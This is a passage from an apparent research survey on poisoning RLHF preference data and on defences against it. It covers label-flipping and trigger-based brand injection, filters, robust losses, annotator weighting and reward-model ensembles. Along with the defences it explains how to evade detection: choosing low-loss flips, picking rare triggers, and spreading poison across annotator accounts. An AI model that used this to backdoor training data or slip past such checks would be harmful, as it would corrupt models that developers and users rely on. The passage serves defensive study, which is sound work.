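The method improves accuracy in every row, but on HH-RLHF it gains most when no labels are flipped (4.3 points) and least when 40% are (1.1 points). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from handling noise already in the dataset. On RewardBench, with 40% of labels flipped, the method raised accuracy on reasoning from 72% to 86% but lowered it from 71% to 69% on safety and from 44% to 35% on the harder chat comparisons. The safety loss was much larger for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, where accuracy fell from 77% to 57% with 20% of labels flipped. The method discards whatever is hard to learn, so it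 may be discarding unflipped safety labels too.

Zhang and colleagues plot the losses of clean and flipped comparisons and show that the two groups separate more clearly under their method than under standard training. They do not report what share of the flipped comparisons the filter removed or how many clean ones it removed, so the evidence is about the accuracy of the finished models.

Random flips are also an easy test for this design. If annotation errors flip 20% of comparisons at random, about four correct labels remain for each wrong one on every subject, and a model can learn the right pattern from them. But in the soft-drink example, 96% of the comparisons about the drink were poisoned. Both reward models receive the same batches, so both would probably learn that praising the drink is good and then pass the poisoned comparisons to each other as reliable data.

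### Filters that ignore which response won

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a single reward model on the full dataset, compute the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each comparison, and drop the comparisons with small gaps. They reason that a label records one person's choice, while the Bradley-Terry model describes a probability. If 55 people in 100 would choose response A, labeling the comparison "A" treats a near tie as a certainty. This rounding error is smallest when the preference probabilities are high and similar across the dataset.

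To test whether a small gap indicates doubt, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 HH-RLHF comparisons 12 times each. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, fewer than 40% of comparisons received a unanimous verdict, and GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, more than half received a unanimous verdict, and GPT-4 agreed with the label 83% of the time.

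This measure also misses some flipped labels. Reversing a label swaps which response counts as preferred but leaves the absolute difference in scores unchanged, so a flipped label on a clear-cut comparison passes the filter. Wang and colleagues planted their poison in the quarter of the data with the smallest differences under a clean reward model. If the developer's model gave similar scores, dropping that quarter would remove all the flips without identifying which labels were flipped. But training on the poison might widen those differences first, and Wang and colleagues tested only a filter based on loss.

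A filter based on the signed difference would catch more reversed labels, but it can also throw away useful data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) included one as a baseline in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. They tuned a model with DPO, kept only the comparisons whose preferred response beat the rejected one by a set margin in the model's implicit reward, and tuned again. A second language model judged the results against the untuned starting model. The filtered policy won 62.6% of the time on summaries, compared with 57.7% for ordinary DPO, but 55.1% on dialogue, compared with 59.9%.

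### What happened when the flips were chosen

Wu and colleagues tested filters against an attacker who wants one particular response to score highly. Their simplest attack, rank by distance, flips the labels of comparisons whose losing response resembles the target. Resemblance can mean a similar score from a clean reward model or a similar internal representation of the text. They also developed an attack that estimates how each flip would change the trained model, but it required too much computation to run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

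In the language-model experiment, the target was the response that a clean reward model scored lowest in the entire dataset, making it the hardest one to promote. Wu and colleagues measured success as the share of other responses that the target outscored after training. They attribute the attack's success there to the many identical or similar responses in the dataset, because flipping the labels around one response then sends a strong, consistent signal. The attack also changed the policy's choices. For a randomly chosen target response that the clean policy picked less than 1% of the time, flipping 1% of the labels raised the rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

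They tried three defences in this setting:

- Spectral filtering represents each comparison as a list of numbers and removes those that stand out along the direction in which the data vary most.
- Loss filtering trains a reward model, removes the comparisons with the highest loss and trains again. Wu and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, a figure that a real developer would not know.
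- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels during training, which limits how much any one label can teach, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

With 0.3% of labels flipped, the attack stayed nearly 100% effective after each defence. The dataset had about 30,000 comparisons, so roughly 90 labels were flipped, and the loss filter removed about 135 comparisons. Wu and colleagues report the attack's success after filtering but not how many of the flipped labels the filter found. The filter may have missed nearly all of them, or removed many and left enough for the attack to work. The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, and the others five times.

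ALIBI was the strongest defence outside language, but it had no useful effect on the language model. On product recommendations, with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of attacks that promoted a target from 100% to about 60%, and of attacks that demoted one to about 40%. It also helped in two of three simulated robot tasks and in Atari games, where loss filtering was often about as good. Spectral filtering was generally ineffective, and no defence worked well in every setting.

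Wang and colleagues tested one filter against their length attack, in which they flipped 5% of the labels. They removed the 5% of training comparisons with the highest loss and repeated the pipeline:

| | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | n/a | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.5% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
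| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The filter reduced the extra length by about 40% but hardly changed the reward model's preference for longer responses. Most of the poison therefore probably survived, which is expected because the attacker chose comparisons that produce little loss when flipped. The filtered reward model's safety accuracy returned to the clean level, but the policy tuned with it gave more harmful answers than the policy tuned with the poisoned reward model. A developer who checked only the reward model would have concluded that the filter had repaired the damage.

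The reason harmfulness rose is less certain. The highest-loss comparisons may include honest safety labels that are rare or difficult, and removing them would weaken the safety training. The figures have no error bars, and a change of two percentage points could be partly chance.

### Looking at what a comparison rewards

A developer can examine what kind of behaviour a label encourages, rather than whether a reward model agrees with it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFER* with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained one on the internal activity of a reward model built from about 102,000 safety comparisons. Of its 16,384 features, they kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related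 to safety.

Each comparison then gets a score, which is higher when the preferred response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than the rejected response does. Shi and colleagues report that discarding the lowest-scoring comparisons improves the reward model's safety performance. They also use the scores for an attack, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, which damages safety but leaves performance on ordinary chat almost unchanged.

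Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the sign of its score. If an attacker flips a comparison that scored +5, it then scores −5 and moves to the bottom of the list, where the filter would remove it. This filter only works if the developer learned the features from clean data and knew in advance that safety was the target. A filter built on safety features would have no basis for flagging comparisons that favour a soft drink.

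### Treating wrong labels as rare exceptions

Bukharin and colleagues avoid making a separate decision to keep or discard each comparison. Their method, R3M, gives every comparison its own correction δ, which the training process can use to explain away a label that doesn't fit:

$$P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) + \delta\big)$$

A positive δ makes the recorded label look more probable without any change to the reward model. To stop the training from explaining away everything, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the size of δ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If g is the gap between the preferred and rejected scores, the best correction is

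$$\delta = \max\Big(\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - g,\; 0\Big)$$

The flipped label in the earlier example has a gap of −1.2. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and δ is 1.2, which cancels the gap. An ordinary reward model would push the two scores together with a strength of 0.77, but R3M pushes with a strength of 0.5 because it caps the push from any comparison at λ. With λ = 0.8, the threshold moves to −1.39, so the same label would get no correction. λ therefore determines how many comparisons the method treats as suspicious.

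The method's guarantee covers an idealised case with a finite list of prompts and responses. If s of n labels are corrupt and there are d prompt-response pairs, the average squared error of the learned rewards is at most proportional to (4s + Cd)/n, where C is a constant. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the dataset grows if the number of corrupt labels is fixed, but if their share is fixed, the 4s/n part of the bound stays the same.

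An average over all training comparisons can also hide a targeted attack. A reward model that is wrong by three points on 0.3% of comparisons and right on the rest has an average squared error of only 0.027. The guarantee could easily hold even if the model overrated the attacker's content every time.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M in three simulated robot tasks with three kinds of corruption. One made labels more random when the two options were close in quality, and another imitated annotators who give too much weight to the most recent events. The third, which was closer to an attack, reversed the labels on the comparisons with the largest true difference. With 6.25% of labels reversed, R3M did better than ordinary training in two tasks and slightly worse in the third. At the heaviest setting, about 25%, both methods largely failed. The R3M policies earned 16% to 26% of what a policy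 trained on the true reward would earn, and the ordinary ones earned 8% to 21%.

For one setting of each kind of corruption, Bukharin and colleagues found a much higher share of corrupt labels among comparisons that received a positive correction than among those that received none. This comes close to measuring detection, but they do not report what share of all corrupt labels the method caught.

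On language tasks, they flipped 10% and 20% of labels at random and compared only the quality of the tuned policies, where R3M beat DPO. With no labels flipped, R3M's dialogue policy won 64.1% of comparisons with the untuned model, against 59.9% for DPO. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 10.8% of those in a summarisation dataset. Claude 3 agreed with the recorded label less often on the corrected comparisons than on the others.

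### Weighting the annotators

When several people label the same comparison, a developer can also estimate how reliable each person is. Huang, Zong and colleagues use these estimates to infer the most likely true label, then give more weight in training to comparisons on which annotators largely agree (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ICML 2026). They report less noise in the training data and better results than common methods. They studied inconsistency between honest people, so their results don't show how well the method would work against someone who lies selectively.

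A standard way to combine labels gives each annotator a weight based on their estimated accuracy. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one reliable annotator can outvote five unreliable ones. Suppose the reliable annotator is bribed and supplies 4,700 labels, 90 of them false and about the target and the rest as careful as before. Their estimated accuracy drops from 90% to about 88% and their weight from 2.2 to 2.0, so they can still outvote four of the less reliable annotators.

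The method also needs several labels for each comparison, and most public datasets have only one. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share of people who prefer one response, to within ten percentage points, can take 28 to 97 labels, depending on how evenly people are split and the confidence level required.

Simple majority voting, which Wu and colleagues recommend, needs fewer labels but gives little protection on contested comparisons, where Wang and colleagues concentrated their flips. In Wu and colleagues' example, four of 70 annotators are malicious. If honest annotators would pick the target response 5% of the time, the attackers raise its chance of winning from 5% to 10% under a single label, but only from 0.7% to 3% under a majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators. If honest annotators would pick it 40% of the time, the attackers add 3.4 points under a single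 label and 5 points under a majority vote.

### Rare poison among common disagreements

When poison is rare, a detector with a false positive rate of only 5% already flags mostly honest comparisons, and reward models contradict honest labels far more often than that. Zhang and colleagues' standard reward model, trained on HH-RLHF without planted errors, agreed with 68% of the test labels and contradicted 32%. Suppose a developer flags every comparison whose label a model like this contradicts. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the results depend mainly on how much poison there is:

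| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | Honest comparisons flagged | Precision if the rule catches all the poison | Precision if it catches 68% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40,000 | 19,200 | 68% | 59% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 25,600 | 44% | 35% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 30,400 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 31,904 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The last column covers randomly flipped labels. A model that agrees with 68% of honest labels contradicts 68% of them if they are reversed. The figures for high rates are somewhat optimistic, because a reward model trained on so many wrong labels would be less accurate.

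The rule looks useful in an experiment with 40% random noise, but when only 0.3% of comparisons are poisoned, it flags more than 100 honest comparisons for each poisoned one. Dropping everything it flags would remove about a third of the data. Reversing the flagged labels would be worse, because it would correct at most 300 poisoned labels and corrupt nearly 32,000 honest ones.

For half of the flags to be correct at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the rule could flag at most about 0.3% of honest comparisons, a hundredth of the share it flags now. Requiring several held-out models to contradict the label would help by removing errors that only one model makes. But the rule would still flag honest labels that reflect unusual taste, however many models the developer trained.

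With a stricter threshold, a flagged comparison is more likely to be poisoned. Suppose the 1.2% of HH-RLHF that R3M flagged were all honest comparisons, and the method also caught all 300 poisoned ones. About 1,500 comparisons would then be flagged, few enough for a person to read, and one in five would be poisoned. But this calculation assumes that the poisoned comparisons strongly contradict the reward model, and Wang and colleagues chose their flips to avoid that.

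Grouping the flags by annotator can make a weak signal much stronger. In the publicly available safety dataset with about 330,000 pairs and 70 annotators, 0.3% of the labels is 990. If one annotator planted them all, they would make up about 21% of that person's 4,700 labels. Wang and colleagues' clean reward model contradicted about 30% of the test labels from this dataset, so it should contradict about 30% of an honest annotator's labels, with a sampling error of less than one point. It would contradict about 45% of the attacker's labels if it contradicted every planted one, and 38% if it contradicted 70% of them.

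Honest annotators also differ in taste, so a developer would first need to know how widely their rates vary. An attacker with many accounts could spread the same 990 labels among them. Across all 70 annotators, that would be about 14 each, too few to move anyone's rate by half a point.

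## Controlled experiments that compare scores on the same response

A filter for comparisons relies on recorded labels, but the responses a policy writes during tuning have none. A developer can still score each response with several reward models and measure how much the scores differ. Most research on this method concerns reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a reward model's mistakes with no attacker involved. The most direct test against deliberate poisoning used an ensemble of policies and measured how much the ensemble weakened the attack, but not whether the ensemble could detect it.

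### Putting scores on a common scale

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores, so one reward model might score responses A and B at 6.0 and 5.0 while another scores them at 1.0 and 0.0. Both score A one point higher, but a rule that takes the lowest score would always use the second model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this during training by adding a small penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The penalty pulls the sum towards zero, so in the example both models would end up near 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

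A developer can also remove the constant afterwards by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt. Some tuning algorithms already do this, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses one as its baseline. But the subtraction can hide poison. Suppose a poisoned model adds three points to any response that praises a soft drink. If one of eight responses does so, it keeps a bonus of about 2.6 points after the subtraction. If all eight do, the bonus is zero, so the disagreement vanishes once the policy has fully learned the poison. A developer can avoid this by instead subtracting the score of a fixed response written by the starting policy.

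A third option is to compare predictions about pairs of responses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) takes each model's predicted probability that people would prefer one response to the other, and measures disagreement as the variance of those probabilities. Any constant that a model adds to both scores cancels, but large differences in score become nearly equal probabilities. A lead of three points becomes a probability of 95% and a lead of six becomes 99.8%, so an extreme score from a poisoned model looks much like a confident score from a clean one.

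### Combining five scores

Once the scores are comparable, the developer needs a rule that turns them into one reward. The simplest is the mean. The median is the middle score, and the minimum is the lowest. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{combined}} = \bar r - \lambda s$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the scores, s is their standard deviation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a multiple of the variance instead, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily.

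Suppose five clean models give a response about the soft drink scores of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, and that poisoning a model adds three points to its score. With λ = 1, the rules give these results:

| Poisoned models | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Spread (s) | Mean minus spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
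| 1 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.2, 2.9, 3.3, 3.1, 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 3.2, 2.9, 3.3, 3.1, 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 2.96 |

Suppose the policy also writes an ordinary response that every model scores at 0.5. With one poisoned model, the mean ranks the soft-drink response above the ordinary one, and the other three rules rank it below. With four poisoned models, only the minimum still ranks it below, and with five, no rule does.

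As with votes, the spread is the same whether one model is poisoned or four are. An alarm set at a spread of 1.0 would catch both cases, but a developer couldn't tell from the scores which models were poisoned. Removing the outlier would fix the ensemble with one poisoned model, but it would discard the only clean model in the ensemble with four.

The minimum has its own weakness if the attacker wants to suppress something, such as refusals of harmful requests. If one of five models is poisoned to subtract three points, the scores might be 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and −3.0. The median is still 0.1, but the minimum is −3.0, so the attacker controls the reward with a single model.

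### An attack that inserts a brand

*PoisonBench*, which supplies the attack for the main test of an ensemble, includes two kinds of poisoning. In both, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt. In content injection, a language model also lightly rewrites the preferred response so that it mentions a chosen entity (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). In alignment deterioration, the attacker also swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The researchers favoured pairs of similar overall quality for these swaps, because reversing them is harder to notice.

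For content injection, they define attack success as the increase in how often the model mentions the entity when the trigger is present, compared with a model trained on clean data. A stealth score is 100% if the two models mention the entity equally often when the trigger is absent.

The experiments covered 21 language models tuned with DPO. With 3% of HH-RLHF poisoned, average attack success across the four entities ranged from 0.7% to 82% depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently safer. The alignment deterioration attack, with 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset poisoned, cut helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present. It had less effect on truthfulness and honesty.

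Content injection is hard to detect by looking for implausible labels. An independent reward model gave the rewritten responses average scores of 57 to 61, depending on the entity. The original preferred responses averaged 59 to 61, and the rejected ones about 55. A clean reward model would therefore tend to agree with the poisoned label, since the attacker has only added a brand name to a response that was already the better one.

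The researchers also varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency f with which the model mentions the entity:

$$\log f = a r + b$$

For Llama-3-8B and "Tesla", a is 143 and b is −7.4, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.09% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

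The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but this fitted curve is nearly flat at poisoning rates below 1%. The curve is also only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B and "Tesla", it predicts a frequency of 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, while the main experiment found 65%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it predicts a frequency above 100%.

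The choice of trigger can affect an attack's success more than raising the poisoning rate by a percentage point. The "Tesla" attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 5.6% of the time when the trigger was the everyday question "What do you think?" and 94% of the time, at the same poisoning rate, when it was "energy saving mode", which rarely fits the surrounding text.

### Twenty policies vote against the attack

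Ghitu and Wicker ran the content injection attack against the 20-shard ensembles for which they had calculated certificates. They poisoned about 10% of HH-RLHF, used "What do you think?" as the trigger and tuned three models with DPO. In each case they compared one policy trained on the full dataset with 20 policies that vote on every token. The table gives attack success at two temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random:

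| Model and entity | One policy, 0.25 | Ensemble, 0.25 | One policy, 0.8 | Ensemble, 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B, Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-1B, Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| OLMo-1B, Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B, Immigration | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, Trump | 3.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
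| Gemma2-2B, Starbucks | 4.5% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tesla | 10.9% | 0.5% | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Immigration | 33.6% | 3.7% | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Trump | 26.8% | 1.4% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Starbucks | 8.9% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Tesla | 24.1% | 1.6% | 31.1% | 1.9% |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons. At a temperature of 0.8, it reduced average attack success from about 25% to 1.8%. Voting also reduced leakage. At that temperature, the single OLMo policy poisoned with "Tesla" had a stealth score of only 74%, compared with 94% for the ensemble, so the single policy's mentions of Tesla changed a great deal even without the trigger.

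This is good evidence that the procedure as a whole weakens this attack. The experiment doesn't test detection, because the procedure doesn't flag comparisons, responses or training runs. The ensemble's votes could in principle serve as a signal, for example if three of the 20 policies kept voting for the same brand name, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report vote counts for the attacked models.

### Why voting helped when every shard was poisoned

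A random split leaves each shard about 10% poisoned. If the attack's success depended only on the share of poisoned data, all 20 policies should have learned the attack as well as the single policy did. At least three things could explain why the ensemble resisted it.

Ghitu and Wicker kept the total number of training steps constant, so the single policy trained for 5,000 steps and each shard policy for only 250. Their settings also list a 100-step warm-up, during which the learning rate is still rising. That would take up 40% of a shard policy's training and 2% of the single policy's. Each shard policy may therefore have learned little, including from the poisoned data, and stayed close to the clean starting model.

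Each shard also held only a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons. That would matter if the attack needs a certain number of them, as Souly and colleagues found for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Training on each shard was shorter too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Finally, voting suppresses behaviour that most policies show only occasionally, and would do so even if every policy were equally poisoned. Suppose that, at the point where a brand could appear, each of 20 policies independently votes for it 30% of the time and otherwise votes for the same ordinary word. The brand then wins an outright majority only 1.7% of the time. The single-policy results fit this explanation. Voting, like a low temperature, favours the most likely word, and attack success was lower at the lower temperature in all 12 cases.

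But by the same arithmetic, majority voting amplifies strong poison. If each policy votes for the brand 70% of the time, the brand wins a majority 95% of the time. Ghitu and Wicker used one of the weaker triggers in *PoisonBench*, and one like "energy saving mode" would have been a harder test. Some of their single policies were also less affected than they might have been. For "Tesla" on Qwen1.5-4B, *PoisonBench* reports 59% success with 3% poison, while Ghitu and Wicker report 24% to 31% with 10%, though the two teams trained their models differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

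Two more runs would have helped to separate the explanations. Training a single policy for 250 steps on one shard would have shown how much of the improvement comes from less data and less training. Having a single fully trained policy always pick its most likely word would have shown how much comes from suppressing unlikely words.

### Ensembles against ordinary reward hacking

Most of the indirect evidence about disagreement comes from work on reward hacking. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, so that they could tell when a policy's real quality had fallen. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the large model had labelled, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement.

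They then tuned a policy against either one small reward model or a combination of five. With best-of-N selection, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores still led to reward hacking when the labels were noisy, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. With PPO, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced hacking, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

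All five reward models were trained on the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. They differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because training each on less data made it worse. The ensemble helped because its members made different errors on unfamiliar responses, so the result is weak evidence about planted poison, which all five would have learned.

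Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether such small differences between models are enough. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. For summaries, accuracy at the largest size was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and they also overrated each other's top choices. Agreement fell further as tuning continued.

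Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In best-of-N selection on summaries at the largest size, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the untuned policy's 85.3% of the time on average. That rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble whose members came from different runs.

Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length, and those tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models in each ensemble all favoured these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues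 explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad responses, but tuning can lead a policy to produce responses unlike those in the training data, where all the models make the same mistake.

Later results for the disagreement penalty are mixed. Ono and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which used a single reward model, with training on an ensemble of three reward models and a variance penalty. They counted how often the tuned policy beat a human-written answer. On summaries, the ensemble won less often in all four settings, for example 6% against 21% with the smallest policy and 82% against 90% with one of the largest. On general instructions, it won more often in both settings, at 38% against 27% and 47% against 42%. Several of these figures come from a single run. The ensemble's members were also smaller than the single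 reward model, to keep the total size the same.

### Shard ensembles built from one base model

A developer who trains 20 reward models on separate shards will usually start them all from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such models share errors that remain however the comparisons are split. If clean reward models already overrate long summaries, an attacker who also wants long summaries strengthens a bias that all the models have, and their scores may not spread at all.

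Shared errors also have an advantage for detecting poison, which the work on reward hacking doesn't consider. The ideal ensemble would disagree only about the poison. If 20 models start from the same base, they probably agree more on clean responses, which makes disagreement caused by poison easier to notice. Building them from different pretraining runs would expose more ordinary mistakes but also raise more false alarms.

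Eisenstein and colleagues saw agreement between reward models fall during tuning in runs without any planted poison, so a threshold that flags 1% of the starting policy's responses would probably flag more than 1% later on. The developer would need to measure the spread in scores at the same stage in clean runs, or compare responses on different subjects within the same run. Neither of the reward-hacking studies tests whether a poisoned subject would stand out in such a comparison.

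Keeping each annotator's work in one shard would help more here than varying the base model, because in the *PoisonBench* fit each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the effect. If an attacker's comparisons make up 5% of one shard and none of another, the formula for Llama-3-8B predicts mentions of Tesla in 79% of triggered answers from the first shard's model and 0.06% from the second's. This prediction extrapolates from one model and one trigger, and from policies to reward models, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

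### Disagreement as a detector of errors

Formenti and colleagues come closest to testing disagreement as a detector, although they look for mistakes rather than poisoning. They compared an ensemble's predictions with a synthetic judge's preferences, which they treated as the correct answers, and their results support using disagreement to find where the ensemble is wrong.

The experiments set the threshold for suspicious disagreement using pairs of responses written by untuned reference policies. The developer chooses a share of these pairs, such as the most disputed tenth, and the rule flags any new comparison with enough disagreement to fall in that share. The rule therefore flags a set proportion of ordinary comparisons. The experiments look for ordinary errors, so they don't give a false positive rate for poison. If the share were a tenth, 0.3% of comparisons were poisoned and the rule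 caught every one, only about 3% of the flagged comparisons would be poisoned.

Formenti and colleagues also use disagreement to search for reward-model errors before a policy exploits them. One language model writes a response on which the ensemble should agree, and a second reads it and writes an alternative meant to make the ensemble disagree as much as possible. On new prompts, the trained pair produced more comparisons on which the ensemble both disagreed strongly and reversed the judge's preference. A developer could adapt this method to look for poison in subjects that the tuning prompts rarely cover. But it can only find errors on which the ensemble's members differ, and Formenti and colleagues warn that the members may agree on a wrong preference.

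In a related test in image generation, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports detectors that flag poisoned pairs using a single reward model's scores. They ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one about two times in three, but caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, if 1% of pairs were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. The detectors used no ensemble, so these results don't show how well disagreement between reward models would detect poisoning.

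### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

Training a shard ensemble need not take more compute than training one model, because each member sees only part of the data. Ghitu and Wicker trained theirs on two graphics processors, with no more steps in total than their single policy. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data, which multiplies the training compute by the number of members. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute, and few developers could afford five pretraining runs for a large model.

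Using 20 reward models during tuning requires 20 scoring passes for each response instead of one. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so 20 full copies take about 280 gigabytes. Ono and colleagues' ensemble took almost exactly as long per training step as ordinary reinforcement learning (7.48 seconds against 7.54 for the smallest policy), but only because they had shrunk the reward models in it.

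One way to save memory is to train a small add-on for each member on top of a single frozen base model, a technique called LoRA. Ghitu and Wicker trained their shard policies this way. It suits a poison detector because the base model isn't trained on the comparisons, so a poisoned comparison still affects only one member. But each response still has to pass through the model once for each add-on, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises LoRA ensembles for their remaining overhead.

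*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses reward models that share one fine-tuned encoder, the large part of the network that processes the text, and each adds only its own final layer. The combined reward is the minimum of their outputs. Scoring takes little more compute than with one model, but training the shared encoder on all the comparisons would let any poisoned ones affect every reward model. A developer could keep the encoder frozen and train each final layer on its own shard of the comparisons, but the reward models would be weaker.

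Other methods use a single reward model instead of an ensemble. The 2024 paper on lightweight uncertainty estimation measures uncertainty by how far the model's last-layer representation of a response is from the training data. That data includes the poisoned comparisons, so responses with the target content may be close to it and receive low uncertainty. Ono and colleagues measure how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response from above its group's average score to below it, and give less weight to responses that need only a small change. A reward model that strongly prefers the target content would need a large change, so the method would treat the poisoned judgment as reliable.

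A developer could instead keep the full ensemble but use it on only a sample of responses. One reward model would drive the tuning, and 20 shard models would score one in 20 responses, chosen at random, which adds about as much scoring work as one extra reward model. If the policy writes 100,000 responses and 2% mention the soft drink, the sample would include about 100 of those. That should be enough to estimate the average disagreement about the drink, although the developer would first have to think of grouping the responses by subject.

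## Controlled experiments that watch the policy during reinforcement learning

A developer who scores responses during tuning can also compare them across checks to find content that becomes more common while earning unusually high scores. The most detailed controlled evidence comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, who ran 24 attacks and measured how often the target appeared after each round of tuning. They didn't build a monitor, but their measurements show what one could have detected and how soon.

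### Twenty-four poisoned runs

The researchers tried to make a model mention each of six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) favourably or unfavourably. They attacked two datasets, which gives 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. The datasets were the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with about 44,000 comparisons, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with about 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on Reddit answers.

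PaLM 2, a Google language model, generated the poison by rewriting preferred responses so that they mentioned the target in the desired tone. At least half of the poisoned comparisons paired such a rewrite, marked as preferred, with the response that annotators had rejected. The rest taught the reward model to favor the desired tone by marking responses that mentioned the target in the wrong tone as rejected. The poisoning rate was 1% for SHP (3,500 comparisons) and 4.6% for HH-RLHF (2,000). The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning, also included rewrites, so the starting policy was already poisoned.

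On clean test comparisons, the poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones, at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on SHP. But when a rewrite was compared with the original preferred response, the poisoned models scored the rewrite higher 88% of the time on HH-RLHF and 90% on SHP, compared with 22% and 65% for the clean models.

The researchers then ran three rounds of best-of-N selection on a policy with 11 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if mentions in the desired tone showed a rising trend and reached at least 10% after the third round. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. These six show the range, as the percentage of responses that mentioned the target in the desired tone:

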